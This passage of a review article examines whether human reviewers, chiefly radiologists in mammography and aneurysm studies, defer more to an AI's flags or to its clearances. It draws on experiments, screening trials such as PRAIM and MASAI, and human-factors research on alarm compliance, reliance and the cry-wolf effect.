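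The researchers call this evidence suggestive because the teachers rated the grader only after marking. A teacher might have rated the grader's ability highly to justify leaving a low mark in place. An unmeasured factor, such as how carefully a teacher read the exercise, could also have affected both the mark and the ratings.

Another problem with the explanation is that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both scenarios. Megalokonomou told PsyPost that this gap between the teachers' opinions and their behaviour was the most surprising finding. If an AI label lowers perceived ability, it can increase the error through perceived ability only if teachers correct less when they think less of the grader, which is the opposite of the proposed explanation. Goulas and colleagues also write that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability for harsh marks,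 and they don't reconcile this with the lower ratings in both scenarios.

The ratings don't suggest that harshness made graders look competent, either. Across both labels, the average ability rating was 0.67 for harsh graders and 1.03 for lenient ones, the opposite of what Amabile's result would predict. Goulas and colleagues point out that the AI's disadvantage in perceived ability was smaller when the mark was harsh, and take this as evidence that harshness signals competence. But they report that teachers' ratings of the AI hardly depended on whether it was harsh or lenient, while their ratings of the human did. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed because teachers thought less of a harsh colleague, not because they thought more of a harsh AI. Perhaps harshness didn't hurt the AI's credibility because teachers assume that a machine is just applying fixed rules.

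Labeling advice as AI-generated doesn't always make people defer to it more. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. The radiologists in Strasbourg corrected an AI's errors more often when they knew it was an AI.

### Wrong flags without wrong clearances

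The Munich aneurysm study gives more direct evidence about flags. Three trainees, three board-certified radiologists and three neuroradiologists read 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. The AI had marked only real aneurysms on ten scans and had made at least one false mark on each of the other ten. When using the AI, the readers had to look at its marks before the original images.

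The false marks made the trainees much less likely to give an "unremarkable" rating but had no such effect on the neuroradiologists. The trainees also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false findings with the AI and 9 without it.

The fall in "unremarkable" ratings exaggerates how many diagnoses changed. Readers used a four-point scale, and some trainees may have moved only from "certainly not present" to "likely not present", which still counts as finding no aneurysm. The trainees' specificity, roughly the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, but the drop was not statistically significant. With the AI's help, they also found every real aneurysm, compared with 69% without it.

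The study didn't test false clearances, since every scan had at least one AI mark. The researchers write that aneurysms the AI missed might also have misled the readers. The readers' comments make this plausible. Many assumed that the software's makers had tuned it for high sensitivity, and these readers worried little about aneurysms it might miss. People who think this way may defer a great deal to clearances.

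Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how wrong advice affected 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on the BI-RADS scale, a standard system for classifying breast findings, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which helped build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct category in 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. This group had only five members, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

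These percentages combine suggestions that were too high with suggestions that were too low. The paper's abstract reports separate results only for those that were too high. On a measure of how far these suggestions biased readers, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. The results therefore show that false alarms sway novices more than experts, but not whether they sway either group more than false reassurance does.

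A newer experiment in Milan has the same limitation. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category, and six radiologists followed 36% of the altered recommendations that they saw before making their own decision. The article doesn't give separate figures for recommendations made more alarming and those made less alarming.

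### Comparing both kinds of verdict

One comparison of flags and clearances outside medicine comes from lie detection. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,040 people each read a stranger's statement about weekend plans and judged whether it was true. They knew that half of the statements were lies. They earned £0.50 for a correct judgment, while the stranger could lose a bonus if accused of lying.

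One group automatically saw the verdict of an algorithm that was right 67% of the time. They followed 87% of its "truth" verdicts but only 40% of its "lie" verdicts. People working without the algorithm accused only 19% of writers, so they would have agreed with most "truth" verdicts anyway. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that people deferred more to clearances.

In another group, people could buy the verdict for £0.05, and about a third did. Von Schenk and colleagues also ran a version in which people could ask to buy the verdict but never received it. Those who asked accused 28% of writers, which is a rough estimate of how many the buyers would have accused without the verdict. The last column below shows inferred acceptance, which is the change from these baselines as a share of the largest change possible.

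| Who saw the verdict | Verdict | Followed it | Would have decided the same way unaided | Inferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | "Lie" | 40% | 19% | 26% |
| Everyone in the group | "Truth" | 87% | 81% | 32% |
| Only people who paid | "Lie" | 85% | 28% | 79% |
| Only people who paid | "Truth" | 94% | 72% | 80% |

By this measure, people deferred about equally to the two verdicts. Those who chose to buy the verdict deferred far more to both. The "lie" verdicts still changed more decisions in absolute terms, because most people would otherwise have accused nobody and so could change only toward accusing.

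The inferred figures are rough. Few people would have accused the writers the algorithm cleared, so the 32% could be anywhere from about zero to 55%. The calculation also assumes that people working alone would have accused flagged and cleared writers equally often. If they tended to suspect the same writers as the algorithm did, they deferred less to both verdicts than the table suggests.

The setting also removes one reason to expect more deference to flags. Heeding a medical warning usually protects the patient, but a reviewer who accepts a "lie" verdict here could cost the writer money. People may find it easier to ignore a warning when acting on it would hurt someone.

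Two medical experiments from 2026 tested both wrong flags and wrong clearances, and neither found greater deference to flags. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents in Ankara written descriptions of 15 invented breast patients, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. For patients with cancer, the ten junior residents chose the right next step in 92% of cases when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrongly low. For patients with benign findings, they did so in 76% of cases when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrongly high.

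False reassurance thus caused the larger drop, but each percentage is based on only about 25 decisions, and the difference between the two types of case was not significant in the statistical model. The residents also never worked without an AI estimate, so each drop combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. Senior residents made nearly as many correct decisions with wrong estimates as with right ones.

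In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with prompts from a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, they did better with the AI than without it, correctly passing 39% instead of 21%. The view that reviewers defer more to flags would instead predict a larger drop in accuracy on these cases than on the missed cancers. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers concluded that AI developers should give priority to avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms.

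This is the strongest evidence here against the view, but it has other possible explanations. The readers became less likely to recall women in both sets of cases, so they may have become more cautious about recalling anyone in the second round, which was always the round with AI. The prompts may also have been weak flags, because the AI marked any region that scored at least 10 on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. AuntMinnie shows one healthy woman's mammogram with three prompts, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, and only two did with the AI. A reader who already suspected cancer might well be reassured by a score of 35. A fairer test of the view would use false alarms with high scores, or prompts without scores.

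## The view that reviewers defer more to clearances

On this view, reviewers defer more to clearances because following one takes no effort and rarely exposes a mistake. A clearance gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking. If a radiologist passes a woman's scan because of a false clearance, nobody examines her again until her next screening or until she has symptoms, so the mistake may go unnoticed for years. Checking a flag, by contrast, often reveals whether it was right. If the radiologist recalls a woman because of a false alarm, further tests show that she is healthy.

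Clearances could also save the most time, because radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal scans, as *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* points out. Software that clears these scans saves time only if radiologists act on its clearances.

### How a clearance can end a search early

Psychologists call it *complacency* when people pay less attention to something because a machine seems to be handling it. In image reading, complacency can cause errors at two stages, which *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* calls search and decision.

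A radiologist searching for cancer can always look longer, and has to judge when more looking is unlikely to find anything. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, note that people often stop before they have searched the whole image when targets are rare. An AI's clearance makes a target seem even less likely, so the radiologist may stop sooner and never look at a cancer the AI missed.

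At the decision stage, the reader has found a suspicious spot and must decide what it is. A clearance may make an uncertain reader more likely to call it harmless. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility*, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when the software had marked the wrong place. Making radiologists look longer would help with errors at the search stage, but not with errors at the decision stage.

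Flags can shorten a search too. Readers who find one abnormality become more likely to miss others in the same image. *Satisfaction of search* describes an experiment that linked such misses to ending the search early. A flag on one spot may therefore have the same effect as clearing the rest of the image.

Patterson and Kunar tested whether an explicit clearance has more influence than no message. Four groups of non-experts, 152 people in all, each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. A message such as "Cancer Present" appeared beside 110 of the images and was right for 20 of them. In two groups, the other 190 images had no message. In the other two, they had a message such as "Cancer Absent", which was wrong ten times. People missed more cancers when every image had a message, and the gap between their miss rates on unflagged and flagged cancers was wider.

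A stated clearance thus seems to make people less careful than silence does. But flags also influenced people, who raised more false alarms on healthy images that the software had flagged. Everyone in the experiment used the software, so the results can't show which verdict had more influence.

Eye-tracking studies give mixed support to the idea of a shortened search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI. With the AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the area of a lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. They also told cancers from healthy cases more accurately overall, although searching less of the breast could still be a problem when the AI has missed the cancer.

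In the British experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed when they used the AI than when they read alone. On these cases, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That difference seems too small to explain such a large drop. Perhaps the readers often looked at the cancer but judged it harmless. However, the number of fixations per second doesn't show how much of the image they searched.

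According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. If clearances cause complacency, correct ones should shorten the search just as much as wrong ones, because a reader can't tell whether a clearance is right. But the experiment had only six correct clearances, so it could easily have missed an effect. According to the researchers' abstract, the readers' fixations also became slightly shorter on healthy cases that the AI had flagged, although AuntMinnie attributes this change to the missed cancers.

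Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, found that three radiologists looked at more of the lungs on chest X-rays when boxes marked suspicious spots. However, the eye-tracking analysis covered only images on which a box correctly marked a lesion, so it doesn't show how the radiologists searched images that the software had cleared.

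The same study recorded the radiologists' decisions on 12 lesions without a box and 12 healthy images with a false one. The radiologists changed 7 of 20 correct judgments to errors when the box was missing (35%) and 8 of 31 when the box was false (26%). One radiologist accounted for 11 of these 15 reversals, while the other two found slightly more of the unmarked lesions with the software on than off. With three readers and so few images, the difference between the two rates is weak evidence that reviewers defer more to one verdict than the other, but the readers clearly differed from one another.

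### An early experiment with unmarked cancers

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) found signs of deference to clearances. The study examined computer-aided detection (CAD), software that places marks called prompts on suspicious parts of a mammogram. Twenty British film readers used the software to judge 60 cases. Half of the cases were cancers, and the researchers deliberately included many that the software had missed.

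The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer. The researchers had not planned a comparison with unaided reading, but this result surprised them, and they then asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each group.

| Case | Prompts | Readers without software | Readers with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer (10) | On the cancer | 90% | 81% |
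| Cancer (11) | Only elsewhere | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer (9) | None | 46% | 21% |
| Healthy (12) | At least one | 87% | 92% |
| Healthy (18) | None | 88% | 94% |

On cancers the software had not marked, readers made the correct decision 46% of the time without the software and 21% with it. Inferred acceptance of these false clearances is therefore 54%. False prompts did not reduce accuracy in this way, since readers made more correct decisions about the healthy women the software had marked when they used it. At first sight, these results fit the view that reviewers defer more to clearances.

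But readers with the software were less willing to recall women in every row of the table, even when a prompt correctly marked the cancer. They may have been less inclined to recall women regardless of the software. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random, and 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

Signal detection theory allows a rough correction for general caution. In the other four rows, the readers with software needed 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations more evidence before recalling a woman, compared with 0.7 more for the unmarked cancers. General caution alone would have lowered the share of correct decisions on the unmarked cancers from 46% to about 33%, so only about half of the drop seems specific to them. The software may also have caused some of the general caution, but this experiment can't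 separate its effect from differences between the readers.

After six experienced readers had reviewed the images, Alberdi and colleagues also judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably undetectable, including four of the nine that the software had not marked. Excluding these six, 54% of decisions on unmarked cancers were correct among readers without the software, compared with 33% among readers with it. The gap remained significant, but only five unmarked cancers were left.

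Better evidence comes from an earlier trial in which 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without prompts, in random order. The prompts did not change the readers' average accuracy, but when Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman tended to move closer to a firm "no recall" with the software. They suspected that the absence of prompts had reassured these readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* describes a later analysis of the trial, in which the absence of prompts made readers less likely to recall a woman whether or not she had cancer. Because the same readers judged the cases both ways, a difference between groups can't explain this result.

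Alberdi and colleagues argue that deferring to clearances may be reasonable. The software placed about two prompts on an average case, and most were wrong, so the absence of prompts could be more informative than their presence. If so, readers may have trusted the absence of prompts because of how this software had performed, not because people generally find clearances more persuasive.

The experiment also shows how easily false clearances go unnoticed. The software missed 20 of the 30 cancers (67%), compared with about 30% in the readers' earlier trial. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire comparing the two studies. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers in both. Five found its prompts more useful than in the earlier trial, because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

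### "Normal" tags and alerts in Germany

PRAIM, a German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, observed radiologists reviewing both flags and clearances in everyday practice. The software tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" before a radiologist reads them. Its alerts, called the "safety net", appear only after a radiologist has judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal. One tab of the worklist shows only the examinations tagged "normal", so that radiologists can read them quickly one after another.

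Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw, which led to 541 recalls. Of the women recalled after an alert, 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group, so radiologists often had good reason to change their minds. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right, but Eisemann and colleagues plan to check with two to three years of follow-up.

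Radiologists agreed with about 95% of the "normal" tags, but the control group suggests that this high rate does not reflect much greater deference to clearances. The AI also rated the control group's examinations, but the radiologists' software did not display its verdicts.

| Examinations that the AI rated normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
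| Woman recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Biopsy | 82 (5.3 per 10,000) | 86 (8.0 per 10,000) |
| Cancer found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

Radiologists sent almost the same share of tagged examinations to a conference as of comparable examinations without a tag. If the tags had led them to drop many of their suspicions, the share should have been lower for tagged examinations. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may have usefully discouraged unnecessary recalls, but these raw figures don't show that effect either. On this evidence, radiologists would have passed nearly all of the tagged examinations without the tag.

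The cancer figures look more worrying. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations in the AI group, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. If the tags caused the whole difference, they led radiologists to falsely reassure about 16 women. But the numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of the gap, and the way radiologists chose their software makes the comparison unreliable.

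Eisemann and colleagues placed an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted a report in the AI viewer. Radiologists could choose the viewer for each examination after seeing the tags in the worklist. Some read all the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because consensus conferences were easier when everyone had used the same software, and because the AI viewer at first lacked the ability to enlarge all four images at once, which helps with suspicious cases.

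A radiologist who noticed something suspicious on a tagged examination might have switched software for the same reasons. The cancer would then count towards the control group even though the tag had misled nobody. But this explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because the control group should then also have had more consensus conferences. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main results for the choice of viewer, but not the counts of cancers among tagged examinations.

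The similar conference rates don't prove that the tags had no influence, either, because any of three things could have hidden an effect. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. Either could send the examination to a conference, so a radiologist who never saw the tag could send one that the other had cleared because of it. Some radiologists in the control group may have seen the tag before switching software. More women in the AI group had dense breasts (36%, compared with 31%), which tend to lead to more recalls.

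The tags may have affected speed more than decisions. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those without a verdict. But the researchers could not time readings in the control group, so nobody knows how long the tagged examinations would have taken without a tag. Examinations with a safety-net alert took a median of 99 seconds, but these were the most suspicious images, and the alert presumably added time by prompting a second look.

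Spending less time on tagged examinations makes sense in any case. Radiologists read examinations in an average of 39 seconds with the tag and 67 seconds without it. Counting one reader per examination, they spent about 84 hours on tagged examinations for each cancer they found, compared with about 70 minutes per cancer on untagged ones.

Even with perfectly matched groups, comparing 95% with 48% would be unfair, because radiologists always had to reverse a decision to accept an alert but usually didn't have to reverse one to follow a tag. For a fair comparison, the software would also need to show a message suggesting that an examination is normal after a radiologist has called it suspicious, which it doesn't do.

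Showing the alert late may also protect the radiologist's own search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared people who saw prompts immediately with people who first searched the mammogram alone. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms, although they missed 11% of correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% for people who saw the prompts at once. These results suggest that people didn't search carelessly when they knew help was coming, although other researchers had worried that they would.

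### Giving cleared scans fewer readings

If radiologists pass nearly every scan that the AI clears, a screening programme could have one radiologist read those scans instead of two, or none, which researchers call *triage*. Whether this is safe depends partly on whether radiologists would have caught the cancers in the scans that the AI clears.

The studies in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* differ on whether radiologists had found the cancers that the AI rated as low-risk. In a Spanish dataset, the AI rated 13 of 113 cancers as low-risk. All 13 were *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a screening has found nothing. The original radiologists had therefore missed them too, and skipping the human reading would have lost none of the cancers they found. In a German dataset, however, the AI gave a low-risk rating to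 9 of 114 cancers that radiologists had found, and in a Swedish one, to 7 of 68. The Spanish and German studies used the same version of the AI and the same threshold, so neither explains why their results differ.

Estimates of how triage would perform are generally encouraging. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled several ways of using AI in place of a second reader. One would have cut the workload by 37% without missing any cancer that routine screening found, and another would have cut it by 44% but missed one cancer. Roy, Sossavi and Molière reviewed the research in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* and concluded that triage consistently halves the workload without compromising detection.

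Models of triage can leave out the effect of deference, though. If a model reuses decisions that radiologists made during ordinary double reading, it depends on the assumption that the one remaining radiologist would decide the same way after learning that the AI had cleared the scan and that no colleague would check it. If knowing this made the radiologist complacent, they would find fewer cancers than the model predicts.

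A large Swedish trial, MASAI, tested triage with real readers, using an AI's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists read each examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compares interval cancers among women screened with the AI and women who had standard double reading. This is a useful test because a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist wrongly cleared may later appear as an interval cancer.

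The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so any complacency the AI caused did not make the overall result worse. But the AI also helped radiologists find more cancers during screening, some of which would otherwise have become interval cancers. This benefit could hide extra misses among the scans that the AI rated as low-risk. Separating the two effects would require comparing interval cancers among low-risk scans alone.

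### Results that would count against the view

Reviewers could defer to clearances without deferring to them more than to flags. The comparative claim would be false if, on equally difficult items, false alarms reversed at least as large a share of reviewers' correct decisions as false clearances did. Existing studies don't settle this, because the items in the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues were probably not equally difficult, and the study of second readers by Sossavi and colleagues had no unaided baseline.

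A screening programme could test whether clearances cause deference at all by showing the "normal" tag on a random half of the examinations the AI clears and hiding it on the other half. Radiologists would have to use the same software for both halves. If the two halves had equal numbers of conference referrals, detected cancers and later interval cancers, the tag would not be changing the radiologists' decisions. If reading times were also equal, the tag would probably not be shortening their search.

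Such a trial would have to be very large, because cancers are rare among tagged examinations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in PRAIM, researchers would need about 260,000 tagged examinations in each half, roughly as many as the AI rated normal in all of PRAIM. A laboratory experiment could be much smaller, since researchers can choose how many falsely cleared cancers to include. But Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers adjust to how many cancers they expect to see and how many they expect the software to miss. A result from a test set with many missed cancers may therefore not hold in a clinic, where a radiologist can read thousands of cleared scans without seeing a missed cancer.

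## The view that deference follows the AI's record of errors

Reviewers may learn how often the AI's flags and clearances turn out to be right, and trust each accordingly. A radiologist would start to discount the software's flags if it raised many false alarms, and its clearances if it missed many cancers.

The idea comes from research on alarms. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Meyer had students make decisions in a simulated production plant with the help of a warning indicator. The results suggested that people have two kinds of trust in a warning system, one behind compliance (acting on a warning) and the other behind reliance (holding back when there is none). Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) then analysed how an ideal user would respond to warnings. This user's compliance depends only on how often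 flags are right, and reliance only on how often clearances are right, as Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). False alarms should therefore make people respond less to flags without making them trust clearances any less.

### When to act on a flag

The costs of the two possible mistakes determine how accurate a flag must be to deserve a response. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, that a needless action on a fine item costs *C_fa*, and that letting a harmful item pass costs *C_miss*. If *p* is the flag's predictive value, acting on it costs (1 − *p*) × *C_fa* on average, and ignoring it costs *p* × *C_miss*. Acting is cheaper when

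*p > C_fa ÷ (C_fa + C_miss)*

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless action, the right-hand side is 1/21, or just under 5%. A reviewer with no other information should then act on flags even if 19 out of 20 are false.

In the earlier example, an AI checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are harmful, and 15% of its flags are right. A reviewer who can't examine the items should act on the flags if a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless action. Acting on cleared items, of which about 0.1% are harmful, makes sense only if a miss is over 940 times as bad. Between these two figures, the reviewer should follow every verdict, although 85% of the flags are wrong.

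A reviewer who can examine the items should combine what they see with the AI's verdict. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless action, the reviewer should override a flag when what they see is at least 3.6 times as common among fine items as among harmful ones. They should override a clearance when what they see is at least 47 times as common among harmful items as among fine ones. The ideal reviewer needs evidence about 13 times as strong to override a clearance as to override a flag.

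If half of the items were harmful and both mistakes were equally serious, flags would deserve more deference, because the required ratio would be 18 for overriding a flag and 9.5 for overriding a clearance. All these ratios assume that the AI and the reviewer don't tend to struggle with the same items. Deferring more to one verdict is therefore a bias only if the difference in deference is larger or smaller than accuracy and the seriousness of each mistake justify.

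Meyer's independence also applies to predictive values, not raw numbers of mistakes. If the AI in the example caught only 50 of the 100 harmful items and still raised 495 false alarms, its flags would be right 9% of the time instead of 15%. A sensible reviewer might then comply with flags less often because of the misses. To test the theory properly, researchers have to change one predictive value while holding the other constant.

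### Do false alarms also make people trust silence less?

Early experiments seemed to support Meyer. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) ran two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone and searched for targets on the ground while an automated aid helped them watch for system failures. With unreliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of the failures. Misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks, presumably because participants had to keep watching the instruments themselves. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance are relatively independent.

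However, Dixon and colleagues later wrote that false alarms in these data had appeared to affect both. They added that the experiments were too small and the measures too crude to establish this. They saw a similar hint in an eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. When the aid often raised false alarms, pilots looked more at the instruments it was supposed to watch for them.

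Dixon and colleagues designed their gauge experiment as a stronger test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while checking whether a gauge had left its safe range. One group had no aid, and the others had aids with very different error records over 80 trials. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

| Aid | Alarms that were right | Silences that were right | Response time after a correct alarm | Agreement with correct silences |
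|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 s | 93% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 s | 92% |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 s | 82% |

False alarms clearly reduced compliance. Students who had heard many of them took about four times as long to respond to a correct alarm as students with a perfect aid, and longer than students with no aid (0.91 seconds). Misses didn't slow responses to alarms, but they made students less likely to agree with the aid when it gave no alarm.

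The disputed finding is that false alarms also reduced reliance. False alarms hardly changed how often students agreed with the aid when it was correctly silent, so the evidence comes from the joystick task. Dixon and colleagues reasoned that students who trusted the aid to warn them would leave the gauge alone and concentrate on the joystick, so they took larger tracking errors as a sign of less reliance. In the seconds before any alarm or failure, the average tracking error was 243 in the group with many false alarms and 182 in the group with many misses, compared with 98 and 131 in the other two groups.

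But the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, so a student who expected an alarm that would need checking had good reason to look at the gauge early. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation and objected that looking early should have made responses faster, not slower. Yet students with the perfect aid could press the button without checking anything, so students with the false-alarm-prone aid may have saved some time by looking early and still been slower. If so, they looked early to prepare for the next alarm rather than because they distrusted the aid when it was silent.

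Dixon and colleagues offer two other explanations. The frequent alarms may have distracted students from the joystick. Or false alarms may have damaged trust in the whole aid, because people notice a false alarm at once but may discover a miss only later, if at all.

Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing*, found the same asymmetry in a target detection task. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses lowered only reliance. Rice and McCarley suspected that false alarms are easier to notice than misses.

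Another possible explanation is that people prefer an aid whose habits match their own, so a cautious person would agree more with a cautious aid. Bartlett and McCarley (2018) tested this in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, using a simulated baggage screening task with a points system that encouraged people to report threats more or less readily. They found no such preference.

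### Crying wolf

Researchers call the loss of compliance after many false alarms the *cry-wolf effect*. A person may ignore later alarms or, as in the gauge experiment, respond only after checking them. Checking first can be reasonable, but the delay can be dangerous when time is short.

The effect is hard to avoid when dangers are rare. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold then often has a low positive predictive value. Designers usually reduce that value further by choosing a low threshold, because they consider misses worse than false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite air traffic control systems in which well over half of the collision alarms may be false.

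Wickens and Colcombe also tested the effect of lowering the alert's threshold. Student pilots did a steering task while watching a display for aircraft that would come within three miles. In the first experiment, the simpler version of the alert missed 10 of 46 conflicts and gave 10 false warnings. In the second, it missed 4 of 46 and gave 16 false warnings. So the share of warnings that were correct fell from 78% to 72%, while the share of silences that were correct rose from 71% to 82%.

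Pilots complied less with the system that alerted more often, but they steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. This fits Meyer's theory, since the system's silence was more reliable and pilots could pay more attention to steering. The result also suggests that false alarms don't have to harm another task, as they did the joystick task in the gauge experiment. An aid whose alerts are false a quarter of the time is very different from one that sounds in nine trials out of ten and is wrong almost half the time.

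In hospitals, *alert fatigue* often refers to clinicians paying less attention to warnings because they see so many. It overlaps with the cry-wolf effect, but fatigue could set in even if every alert were correct, because each one takes time. A high override rate doesn't prove that either has occurred, since most of the flags may have been wrong. In the example with 585 flags, a tired reviewer who dismissed 85% of them at random would have the same override rate as a perfect reviewer, but would let through about 76 of the 90 harmful items the AI had flagged. An organisation can tell the tired reviewer from the perfect one only by checking what happened to the correct flags.

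### Aids that make both kinds of mistake

Wiczorek and colleagues objected that earlier experiments had used extreme aids, which either never raised a false alarm or never missed anything. This may have made the contrast between the aids' alarms and silences unusually obvious. A silent aid also does nothing to draw attention to its misses.

The researchers therefore gave 60 students an aid that made both kinds of mistake. The students saw nine blurred digits for two seconds and had to say whether one of them was a 3. Before each picture, a red cue signalled "threat" or a green cue signalled "no threat". Students gained 10 points for each correct answer, lost 10 for each wrong one, and learned after every trial whether they had been right. They also did some trials without cues, so the researchers could measure how far each cue shifted a student's criterion from its unaided level.

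In two groups, 90% of the red cues were right, but the green cues were right 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Both groups complied with the red cues to a similar degree, as Meyer's theory predicts. In the other two groups, 90% of the green cues were right and the accuracy of the red cues varied. Contrary to the theory, students relied on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were right but showed no reliance on them when only 75% were.

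The green cues were equally accurate, so an ideal user would have relied on them equally. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that when deciding whether to trust a clearance, people consider how likely the aid is to detect a problem. But the predictive values imply that the aid with the more accurate red cues caught slightly fewer targets, about 89% compared with 92%. The students therefore seem to have trusted the whole aid less because of its false alarms.

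False alarms being easier to notice than misses can't fully explain this result, because both cues were visible and students received feedback on every decision. Students may still have paid more attention to the red cues, or cared more about avoiding misses, even though they lost 10 points for either mistake. With only 15 students in each group, the comparison could detect a large effect, such as the loss of reliance, but couldn't rule out an effect of misses on compliance.

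Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested whether fear of misses was responsible. They gave 72 students a similar task and let them give up two points to look at a picture again. Half believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system. The others believed they were sorting two types of tissue, which the software labelled "A" and "B". Each student had an aid prone to false alarms, an aid prone to misses, or one whose two verdicts were each right 80% of the time.

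With the false-alarm-prone aid, students checked both flags and clearances often in the cancer version but much less in the tissue version. False alarms may therefore reduce trust in clearances mainly when a miss sounds dangerous. But Wiczorek and Meyer could not explain why the framing made no such difference with the other two aids.

When the aid's flags and clearances were equally accurate, students still checked its clearances more often than its flags, in both versions of the task. Both kinds of mistake lost the same number of points, so neither accuracy nor penalties justify this difference. Students may have feared misses more anyway, or the task may have left them less sure about clearances. They could stop looking once they spotted a 3, but they had to examine all nine digits to be sure there was none, and the picture disappeared after one second.

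### When both mistakes are equally obvious

A newer experiment made false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones with an aid that warned of collisions. According to Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, one version of the aid was always right and three were right 70% of the time. Of these three, one erred mostly by raising false alarms and another mostly by missing collisions.

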